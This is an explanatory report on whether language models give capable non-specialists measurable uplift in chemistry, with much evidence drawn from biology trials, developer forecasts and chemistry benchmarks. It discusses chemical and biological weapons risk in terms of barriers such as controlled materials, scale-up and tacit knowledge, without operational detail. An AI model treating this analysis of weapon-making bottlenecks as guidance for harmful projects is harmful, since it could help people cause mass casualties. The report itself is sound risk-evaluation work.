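# Will language models soon give a capable generalist real help in specialised fields such as chemistry?

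## What uplift means, and who the capable generalist is

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write replies to what a user types; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. They answer hard questions in chemistry, biology and medicine well enough that scientists want their help outside their own specialism. Governments and the companies that build the models worry that the same help could let an untrained person make a chemical or biological weapon, and the larger companies have promised stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability. All of them want to know whether an able person with no training in a field, working with a model, can do specialist work that the same person could not do with the internet alone.

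Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than comparable people do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, count only the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, so people in their comparison group can still use search engines and manuals. People who choose to use a model may be keener or cleverer than people who don't, so the better studies randomly assign participants either to use the model or to join a control group that works without it.

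"Uplift" is also used more loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. RAND, an American research institute, includes any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the word to mean help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next, with no human involved. The word also implies an improvement, although a model can make no difference or mislead people.

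Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared against. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer concluded that Beam added almost nothing to biological-weapons capability relative to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That comparison is sensible before a release, but it doesn't show how much Beam adds over the internet, because two models can be equally helpful and both be far more helpful than a search engine. An internet baseline without AI is also getting harder to set up. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to steer their control group away from the AI summaries that Google now puts above its search results.

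### Why a correct answer is not yet uplift

A correct answer from a model may still give the user no uplift. Suppose a model explains how to purify some harmless compound, and a professional chemist confirms that the explanation is right. The same explanation may be on the first page of search results, where the control group can find it too. The user may not know enough to ask the question, or may get two conflicting replies and act on the wrong one. It is also possible that purification was never what held the user back.

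A language model can give expert-level answers without providing measurable technical uplift, as a large study by Amazon staff and outside weapons experts found. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little relevant education to write plans for simulated attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. In the chemical part of the study, they judged the model's teaching to be at expert level or above in 69% of cases, yet the study found no uplift on the technical measures. People who used the model to revise an existing plan did gain on some operational measures, which have little to do with science.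 The study counted a gain only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, so it could have missed a small technical benefit. Nobody carried out any of the plans.

Most published scores for models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model usually answers without a human user. A chemistry researcher interviewed by Carnegie Mellon University complains that such tests often check only whether a model can retrieve knowledge. Scores can also overstate how well people do with a model's help. Zhang and colleagues found that on biology problems, models working alone often beat the novices using them. This is a good reason to use the design Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, which tests people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people added anything to the model's answers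 or merely passed them on, and whether they did worse than the model alone.

### Who is using the model

Uplift depends on both the person and the task, so the same model can give a lot of it to one user and none to another. A complete novice has no grounding in the subject and little in science generally. The capable generalist is an able, educated person, often an engineer, a physician or a programmer, who has never trained in the field in question. Generalists can read technical prose and notice when a quantity is wrong by a factor of a thousand. They lack field knowledge, such as which of five published methods people really use, what the jargon means, and where beginners go wrong. A trained specialist already has this knowledge, and a team can acquire it by recruiting one, so a model matters most as a substitute for the specialist colleague a lone generalist doesn't have.

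Everyone with a technical education is a generalist in every field but their own, so generalists far outnumber specialists in any given field. What generalists lack is specialist knowledge, and language models contain a great deal of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people are gaining access to rare biological knowledge. Their evidence comes from desk-based work, so it doesn't show whether people can use that knowledge in a laboratory.

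Gupta and colleagues defined the capable generalist through their trial's entry criteria. For chemistry, they required at least one completed college-level course in the subject or a related one, and they excluded anyone who had finished an undergraduate major or minor in it or had equivalent experience. People with less training, they argue, could not act on a model's instructions even if the instructions were perfect. People with more training can already do much of the work, and safety policies mostly concern those whom a model would newly enable. This reasoning holds for that policy question, but a trial that excludes trained chemists cannot measure how much a model helps them. A trained chemist stuck on one unfamiliar step may need only a single good answer to finish.

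Studies often use the label "novice" for people who are close to generalists. Half the participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came from biological fields, though they had minimal laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of bench work. Zhang and colleagues had one group of ten from subjects such as English and philosophy, and another of 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. None of these groups is a sample of experienced engineers with months to spare.

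### Putting a number on the gap

In an invented trial, 100 people attempt a task without a model and 10 succeed, while 100 similar people attempt it with a model and 20 succeed. The absolute difference is 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. (The name comes from medicine, and "risk" here means the success rate.) The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, which is 20/80, or 0.25, with the model and 10/90, or about 0.11, without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25.

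All three figures are correct, and they can leave very different impressions. In the invented cases below, the risk ratio never moves.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 6 |

The headline "the model doubles success" would be accurate for every row. The absolute difference shows how many more people could succeed. If a thousand people try, there are 10 extra successes in the top row and 400 in the bottom one. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but diverges from it when success is common, so it is a mistake to read an odds ratio of 6 as "six times as likely".

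Ratios also don't work when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a sign that the model has made a new capability possible. That conclusion is premature when the control group is small. Even if a quarter of such people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would contain no successes in about one trial in eighteen.

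Researchers therefore report a range beside each estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if researchers repeated the study many times. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model. In the invented trial of 200 people, the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from just under 1 to about 4, so even a doubling does not quite rule out chance. Real trials often have wider intervals. For completion of their whole laboratory workflow, Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the model greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Such a trial has low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect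 exists.

### The stages of a specialist project

Specialist work usually involves several tasks. Someone who wants to make a new pigment has to choose a published approach, turn it into a plan, get the materials and equipment, do the hands-on work, find out why early attempts failed (they usually do), and then scale up from a sample to a useful quantity. Much of the choosing and planning is done in words. Finding faults is done partly in words and partly by looking. Getting materials takes money and permission as well as knowledge, and the hands-on work requires manual skill.

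A project can fail at any stage, so help with only some stages has a limited effect. If each of the six stages has an independent 70% chance of going well, all six go well about 12% of the time. If a model raises the chances for choosing, planning and fault-finding to 95% each, the chance of finishing rises to about 29%. But if the hands-on work succeeds only 10% of the time, the same help raises the chance of finishing from 1.7% to 4.2%. The risk ratio is 2.5 in both cases, while the absolute gain falls from nearly 18 percentage points to 2.5. Real stages are not independent, since a failed batch sends people back to the plan, but a weak stage still limits the benefit of help with the others.

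Researchers who want to know where a model helps therefore measure each stage separately. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to mark each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting laboratory trials into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing the one before. They also distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which requires a person to perform the task competently in a working laboratory, not just describe it.

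Tacit knowledge lies between the two. It is the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced chemist can see that a mixture doesn't look right, or adjust a routine step because one piece of glassware behaves differently from the last, but would struggle to write down how. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, treats tacit knowledge as a key barrier to misuse, alongside expertise, controlled materials and proper laboratory facilities. People disagree about how much of it a model can pass on.

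### Why chemistry, when most of the trials are in biology

Chemistry makes a good test case because the same skills serve drug discovery, new materials and, in the wrong hands, weapons. It often gets lumped together with biology under the label "chem-bio", and the two do share a lot of laboratory technique. As hazards they differ in one basic respect. A pathogen can reproduce, so a small amount may grow in culture and, if it is contagious, spread from person to person after its release. A chemical does not reproduce. The harm it can do has a ceiling set by the quantity that somebody has made and released. (Biological toxins don't reproduce either, so the line between hazards does not follow the line between university departments exactly.)

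Scaling up therefore matters more in chemistry than in biology. A person who has made a tiny sample of a chemical still has to produce it in quantity, and larger batches bring difficulties that small ones don't. For example, a big vessel sheds heat more slowly for its volume than a flask does. A model that helps only with the small sample removes less of the obstacle than it would in biology, where growth can provide part of the quantity.

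Past cases loosely fit this picture. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of incidents involving non-state groups, in which 214 of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent led to its use, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of the 89 biological plots of the same kind, 23 led to use and none reached 100 casualties, so the greater fear of biology rests on what a contagious agent could do rather than on what attackers have done so far. Quantity is only one possible reason so few chemical attacks caused mass harm, since poor planning or delivery would produce the same pattern.

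Most of the human trials, however, were done in biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, of which nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology and one covered several kinds of weapon. The developer of Beam ran a human uplift trial for biology but used multiple-choice questions for chemistry, and conceded that a higher score on the questions does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability. Unpublished chemistry trials may exist, since Signature Science (2026), a contractor, advertises that it designs tests of both biological and chemical laboratory uplift. Until such results appear, the biology trials have to substitute for them. Findings about how well people question a model or plan from its answers have a fair chance of holding in chemistry too, and a much better chance than findings about keeping cells alive.

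## The argument that models will soon help non-specialists more

A trial measures the models of its own day, so any claim about the next ones has to be an extrapolation. The argument that generalists will soon get much more help runs like this:

1. Each generation of models has more knowledge of specialised fields than the last.
2. Models also get better at finding out why an experiment failed, at reading images, and at keeping a long task going.
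3. People learn to use them well.
4. What a capable generalist lacks is mostly what models supply.
5. So the help becomes large within one or two generations.

Checking the conclusion requires putting dates on "a generation". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, in September 2026. At that spacing, one or two generations after Astra would mean roughly October 2027 to November 2028. But the spacing varies a lot. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 29 months before GPT-5.

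Companies also release many models between the numbered versions. Active Site, the non-profit behind Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, took six months to publish its results. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a feature from May 2026, four new frontier models (the most capable of their time) with better biological abilities came out during those six months. By the time a trial is published, companies have usually released newer models than the ones it tested.

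### Which premises have evidence behind them

Growth in field knowledge is the easiest premise to check, because researchers can put the same questions to each new model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, attributes the growth to training data, which includes biology papers, books and online discussions along with everything else. Chemistry has a similar written record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with PhD holders on two private sets of open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology. In biology, the best models went from well below the PhD holders in 2022 to well above them in 2025, and performance in chemistry was catching up quickly.

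In mid-2024, the institute first saw a model beat human experts at diagnosing failed experiments, and in mid-2025 it first saw one beat them at interpreting pictures of laboratory problems. The ability to interpret pictures matters for beginners, who may be able to photograph a cloudy flask but not describe what is wrong with it.

The evidence from long tasks is weaker, because it comes from software. In late 2023 the best models finished fewer than 5% of the institute's programming tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they finished over 40%. But a program that doesn't work usually fails within seconds, and the model can try again at once. A chemist may have to wait until the next morning to find out that something went wrong, so models may not improve as quickly at long tasks in chemistry.

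Small gains in accuracy could suddenly make a model much more helpful. Suppose a project depends on 20 answers from a model, any wrong answer ruins it, and the user can't tell which ones are wrong. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right 36% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all 20 will be right 82% of the time. A benchmark would show a gain of four percentage points, while the user's chance of finishing would more than double. Real users catch some mistakes, so the actual effect is smaller.

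Some evidence suggests that wrong answers did hold people back. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and others from the research groups SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' trial. The mid-2025 models had often given participants incorrect advice, and by 2026 newer models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial with newer models should show more uplift. Active Site has planned a follow-up.

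It is much less clear whether people learn to use models well. In its own laboratory studies, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, Hindustan Times reports, participants who relied heavily on their chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly. We can't infer much about cause from either finding, because participants chose how much to ask, and people may ask more either because they are making progress or because they are stuck. Joe Torres, one of the people who ran the trial, says there is still no good data on "AI power users", people skilled at getting the most out of models. Practice probably makes some difference, but it is still an assumption that people will learn to use models well.

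The premise that models supply what a generalist lacks is also mostly an assumption, and the argument depends on it more than on any other. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) gave an early version of the reasoning, arguing that a language model, unlike a search engine of that time, could combine many sources, pitch the explanation at a non-expert, and bring up a variable that the user didn't know to ask about. An engineer would want much the same from a chemist friend. The paper left open whether the models of 2023 were better teachers than a search engine. A project can also stall on problems that no explanation would solve, such as a missing permit or an unsteady hand.

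### Who predicted what, and when

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three small groups without scientific training asked chatbots how someone could cause a pandemic. The paper concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with little laboratory training.

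That prediction has no date, and it depends on somebody first identifying such an agent. The paper also acknowledges that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". It calls the exercise qualitative and not rigorous. Nobody did any laboratory work, and no group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise can't show how much the students would have found by themselves.

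A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts, testing whether models could fill in difficult steps that people can't learn from Google or a textbook. The models of the day could fill in some of them, but "incompletely and unreliably". In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that extrapolating to the systems expected in "2-3 years" suggested a "substantial risk" that models would become able to "fill in all the missing pieces", "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not ...". The spoken version that Fox News quoted leaves out that condition. Amodei listed chemistry among the fields that concerned him, but Anthropic's research was in biology, and he said only that he suspected something similar might be possible for chemical misuse.

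Amodei expected change so soon because the inputs to training were growing quickly. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give a roughly 6- to 20-fold increase a year. That figure measures inputs to training. A model trained with ten times the resources does not make its user ten times as likely to finish a project, and he gave no formula for calculating the benefit to users from the growth in inputs.

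In February 2025, OpenAI published the *Deep research system card*, the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and writes reports. According to the card, several biology tests indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI's forecast was firmer by June, when *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High". Such models could give meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training" who want to create biological or chemical threats. That description sounds more like a generalist than a complete beginner. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk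 are imminent* (2025) that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3, its reasoning model at the time, to reach this level. He was more worried about people copying what experts already know than about new kinds of threat.

In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product with a "high" classification for biological risk, and Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the classification as covering chemistry too. OpenAI's forecast therefore came true within five months, though OpenAI itself decided that it had. The classification was also a precaution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their protections in 2025 because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.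 These precautions don't show that anyone had observed the models giving such help.

Amodei restated his prediction in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help take "someone with a STEM degree but not specifically a biology degree" through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Such a person fits the description of a capable generalist almost exactly. Amodei also wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, but the essay doesn't give the underlying success rates.

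The two-to-three-year period in Amodei's Senate forecast ended in July 2026. After two years, the models of mid-2025 gave no significant benefit to novices trying to finish Hong and colleagues' laboratory workflow. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that in Anthropic's own tests, PhD-level biologists with a model worked faster and wrote better protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) than those with only the internet, but every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail. These results don't refute a forecast of "substantial risk", and because Anthropic put guardrails in place, ordinary use of its public models can't show what would have happened without them. But two and a half years after the forecast, Amodei himself was still writing "approaching". He seems to have been right about the direction but somewhat early on the date.

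### Was the information public already?

Sceptics in 2023 said that a chatbot could tell people nothing they couldn't find on the internet. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to the end of 2024 in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and mostly agreed. They point out that the MIT exercise had no comparison group using ordinary internet access. RAND then ran a study with 45 participants, in which some groups had only the internet and others also had a language model. The groups with a model did not write significantly better attack plans. OpenAI also found no significant gain in a study with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but left out much of the method.

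The complaint about missing controls was justified for the alarming evidence of 2023, which should count for very little. But the studies with controls also have limits. In one, forty-five people worked in groups and produced only a handful of plans to compare, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's study used GPT-4, which is now two numbered generations old. Peppin and colleagues judged only the models of the time and did not rule out that later ones would add to the risk.

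Newer evidence comparing models with the internet alone does show a benefit, at least for written protocols. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The gain in percentage points depends on the internet group's success rate. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean a rise from 1% to about 4.5%, or from 10% to about 34%.

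Either way, the people in the internet group did worse even though they could look up whatever was public. I think this is the best answer to the objection, because people can't always use the information that is public.

The reason a batch of pigment turned brown may be in one of forty papers, but a beginner who doesn't know what the problem is called won't find it.

Amodei goes further and writes that certain key steps and a lot of practical know-how were never on Google, and that by the end of 2023 models were already providing more than Google could for some steps. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has good reason not to publish the details. His comparison with technical support is easier to assess. Support staff ask a non-technical caller what is on the screen, suggest a fix and ask again, which a manual can't do even if it contains every fact the caller needs. Amodei fears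 that a model could guide someone through a biological process in the same way over weeks or months.

Peppin and colleagues also object that information is only one requirement, along with skill, equipment and materials, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for the biological case. This objection would still apply if models gave better answers.

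### One hard step

A model can greatly improve a generalist's chance of finishing a project even if it doesn't help with every step. Suppose a harmless project has five independent steps, and a generalist working without a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five right is about 3%. If a model raises the chance of success to 90% on four steps and leaves the fifth at 50%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 33%.

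But if the fifth step works only 5% of the time, the same help with the same four steps raises the chance of finishing from 0.3% to 3.3%.

| Chance at the fifth step | Finishing without a model | Finishing with a model | Absolute difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 59% | 53 points | 10.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 33% | 30 points | 10.5 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3 points | 10.5 |

The risk ratio stays the same because the chance of completing the fifth step cancels out. If *h* is the chance of completing all four steps the model helps with, and *b* is the chance of completing the fifth, the chance of finishing is *h* × *b*. The model raises *h* from 0.0625 to 0.656, a ratio of 10.5 whatever *b* is. The absolute difference is *b* × (0.656 − 0.0625), so it shrinks in proportion to *b*. The chance of finishing can never be higher than *b*. In the bottom row, even a model that made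 the other four steps certain to succeed would raise the person's chance of finishing only to 5%.

That ceiling also limits what the next generation of models can add. In the bottom row, raising the four steps that models help with from 90% to 99% would add 1.5 percentage points, while raising the hard step from 5% to 10% would add 3.3. Once models are good at the text-based steps, further progress on those steps adds less and less, and the argument that a large change will come soon depends on progress on the remaining steps.

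In a real project, people can retry a failed step, which can raise their chance of finishing. If the fifth step is delicate bench work that fails at random 19 times out of 20, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. The chance of finishing is then about 26% with the model's help and 2.5% without it. A model that can suggest why the last attempt failed should improve on blind repetition, though critics doubt that text can teach manual skill, which would limit this benefit. But if the 5% success rate means that only one person in twenty can get a necessary material, repeating the step doesn't help the other nineteen.

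### Controlled materials

In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) notes that there are no publicly documented attempts by amateurs to make nerve agents. He attributes this to legal controls on the starting materials, not to a lack of chemical know-how. Taken alone, this supports the critics, because giving people more know-how would change little if they were never held back by a lack of it.

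Jogalekar nevertheless believes that AI makes such attempts "marginally but consequentially more probable". He argues that the line between access to materials and access to knowledge, which people tend to treat as separate barriers, "can be porous". He offers no trial and no estimate of the size of the effect. Part of his case is a forecast that language models will let people use specialist chemistry software that they can't operate now. He also allows that a wave of basement laboratories may never come. His argument gives a reason to doubt that material controls will hold perfectly, but it doesn't show that they are failing.

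The "consequentially" half of his claim is easier to defend. A rise from 0.3% to 3.3% would persuade few engineers to take up pigment-making, but for an attack that could kill many people, three more successes in every hundred attempts would be very serious. How much the rise matters depends on how much harm each success does and how many people try, and a study of models can measure neither.

OpenAI also accepts that materials are an obstacle. It wrote in June 2025 that access to laboratories and sensitive materials "remains a barrier", though not an absolute one, and admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon. A few months earlier, it had called for stronger physical security for the materials. The table shows why that advice becomes more urgent as models improve. With a model, raising the chance of success at the fifth step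 from 5% to 50% adds 30 percentage points to the chance of finishing, compared with fewer than 3 without one.

The same reasoning suggests that organisations with laboratories, staff and legal access to materials will benefit first, because they have no such hard step left. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, relaying reporting by The Guardian in autumn 2026, says that experts see these organisations as the more immediate risk. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told the newspaper that AI amplifies such organisations' existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it.

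In ordinary chemistry, the materials are often easy to get. An engineer who wants to make a new pigment can buy most of the supplies and may be able to borrow a bench at a university, so the project is closer to the middle row of the table than the bottom one. If models start to give generalists a lot of help, the effect should appear in harmless projects like this well before it appears in weapons work.

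## Tests of models on their own

Most of the evidence about models and chemistry comes from benchmarks. They are cheap, and researchers can run the same questions on every new release, so they keep up with the models much better than human trials do. But they measure only whether a model's answers are correct, which is just one of the things a generalist needs.

### ChemBench and its nineteen chemists

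The best-known chemistry benchmark is ChemBench, which Kevin Jablonka's group at the University of Jena published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. It has almost 2,800 questions from undergraduate and graduate chemistry. Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists nine topics, including organic chemistry, materials science, and toxicity and safety. Some questions are multiple choice and others are open-ended. A program scores both kinds by searching the reply for the expected answer, so a model gets full credit for a right answer even if its reasoning is bad.

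A score of 50% on such a test means little until people have taken it too. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka describes asking colleagues in his chemistry department to take one. The questions stored molecules as SMILES strings, which write a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Most chemists don't find these intuitive, so his group had to build a website that drew the molecules. Nineteen chemists took part. Körner writes in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, the university's own account, that the chemists could use Google and chemistry software for part of the study, while the models had only what they had learned in training.

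Leading models beat the chemists on large parts of the test, and many beat the PhD students among them. Jablonka calls this "superhuman", but a model that is good at all nine topics can beat a polymer chemist's average without being better than she is at polymers, because she is close to a generalist on a topic like toxicology. Breadth is still useful to a generalist who doesn't know which kind of chemist to ask.

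Scores on ChemBench have risen a lot. *ChemBenchmark*, an early leaderboard from Jablonka's group at LamaLab, lists GPT-3.5 at 26%, GPT-4 at 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50%. In August 2025, the developers of Intern-S1, an open scientific model, ran ChemBench on it and several other models. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports scores between 81.6% and 83.4% for the model and its three leading commercial rivals.

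The exact size of the rise is uncertain. *QCBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62% on ChemBench, 12 points above its score on the early leaderboard, so the version of the test or the way people run it evidently affects scores. Some of the questions may also have ended up in training data, because anyone can download them. Four models from four developers now score within two points of each other, so the test probably can't separate the best models any more.

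A good ChemBench score is also weak evidence that a model can help with synthesis. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) points out that the benchmark doesn't replace direct tests of products, yields or synthetic routes. A high rank on ChemBench didn't guarantee that a model could calculate, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the top three there but ranked 19th on QCBench's quantitative problems, with a score of 27.4%.

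Jablonka's group also checked whether models expressed less confidence when they were wrong. The chemists sometimes said they were unsure of an answer, but the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, especially on questions about interpreting chemical structures. A specialist may notice such an error, but a generalist has little besides the model's tone to judge the answer by.

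### Harder tests in 2026

Newer benchmarks use harder problems, and scores depend heavily on the type of problem. In *FrontierScience* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems but only 25% on research tasks. Models did better in chemistry than in physics or biology on both sets. On *ChemInsight* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of ten models with 27.8%, while human experts scored only 36.3%. Google has released several newer models since.

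Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed of these tests in *ChemArgus*. They wrote competition-level problems, each a chain of questions in which later answers build on earlier ones. Experts reviewed the problems, and the team tried them on models and students. This filtering lowers scores, because problems that current models solve easily are unlikely to be kept.

Guo and colleagues split each answer into separate points and gave partial credit. Software compared formulas and numbers with the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the explanations, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models tested, but it came last of the seven that saw the pictures, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers. Guo and colleagues say that its marks agreed well with human ones but give no figure.

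They ran each problem in three ways, without tools or web search. The scores below are for three of the models, with pictures included.

| Model | Whole problem at once | One question at a time, building on its own answers | Each question with the correct previous result supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

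A generalist can get the gain in the middle column by asking for one thing at a time. The last column is roughly what a model would score if a specialist corrected each intermediate result, which adds less than six points for any of the three models. Most of the lost points come from mistakes within a single question, which a generalist would struggle to catch. The comparison between models is less reliable because Claude Opus 5 ran inside different software from the others. Guo and colleagues give no human score for comparison and did not test GPT-6 Astra.

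### Knowing molecules and predicting reactions

All of these problems can be solved on paper. Laboratory chemists also have to guess whether a reaction will work, which takes experience as much as theory. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested the two abilities separately.

The paper part tested models without tools on 800 questions about single molecules, such as what a molecule weighs or how many rings it has. Claude Opus 5 scored 96% at its highest setting. Some models were weaker on questions that needed arithmetic, but the gap narrowed when they had more time to reason.

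For the laboratory part, they used 640 reactions from their own company's laboratory, half of which had worked. The results were private, so no model could have memorised them. Each model was given the starting materials, the target and the conditions, and predicted whether the reaction had succeeded. The best models did only modestly better than chance. A simple statistical formula beat every model in seven of the eight reaction types, and longer reasoning gave no significant improvement. Most models outside the Claude family predicted success too often, which is a serious fault in an adviser when every failed attempt wastes a day.

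The models did even worse at picking the better of two catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction. None was significantly better than chance. But with only 95 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small real ability.

I would not read too much into the formula's better predictions. Wang and colleagues had fitted it to data from the same laboratory, an advantage no outside chemist would have, and they didn't ask any chemists to make the same predictions. They also write that it is generally impossible to work out in advance how a reaction will go. Their company automates chemistry and holds private data of the kind they say models need, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The result does show that excellent knowledge of molecules doesn't guarantee good judgement about reactions. A generalist who takes a model's plan into the laboratory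 should expect to have to run the reaction to learn whether the plan works.

### From chemistry agents to general models with tools

In 2023, a language model needed a purpose-built system to do practical chemistry. Coscientist connected GPT-4 to laboratory instruments so that it could plan and run real experiments. ChemCrow let a model call chemistry software that human experts had designed (Exler, Raimann and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Scientific Assistants for Knowledge Extraction*).

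Such systems have since lost much of their lead. Jablonka's group tested two agents with outside tools on ChemBench, and both did worse than the best models without tools. *CHEMSETS*, which compared models on a range of chemical tasks, found that recent general-purpose reasoning models outperform models specialised in chemistry, which did poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on. So a generalist no longer has to find and set up specialist software to get something close to the best help available, at least for written questions.

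General models now also come with their own tools. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models as agents on tasks from real research, such as processing measurements and running simulations. The average score in chemistry and materials science was 48 when the models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for agents, and 43 inside Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Scores in biology and physics were lower in both. These agents can do a fair part of the computer work in a chemistry project but are far from reliable at it.

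### Biology has the better-known tests

People arguing about uplift most often cite a biology benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about finding out what went wrong in an experiment. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts, each taking a portion of the test, averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, but novices who used models scored only 28%. Such results have influenced developers' decisions to add protections.

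The experts' 22% is the average for individuals on very hard questions, and teams of top virologists scored about as well as the models did. The models are therefore less exceptional than the 22% suggests. But a generalist has no such team to consult, so a model that performs like one could be a great help.

The test matters because fault-finding depends heavily on tacit knowledge. High scores suggest that models have learned some of this knowledge from what scientists have written down, but a written test can't measure the rest.

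On other biology tests, models have a smaller lead over experts, or none. LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues published in 2024, is a broad set of questions about practical biology research. One part, ProtocolQA, deals with mistakes in written laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, while human experts scored 54%. This is hard to reconcile with the virology result, since both tests are about finding faults. The two tests used different questions and different experts, and I suspect the choice of experts explains much of the difference in results.

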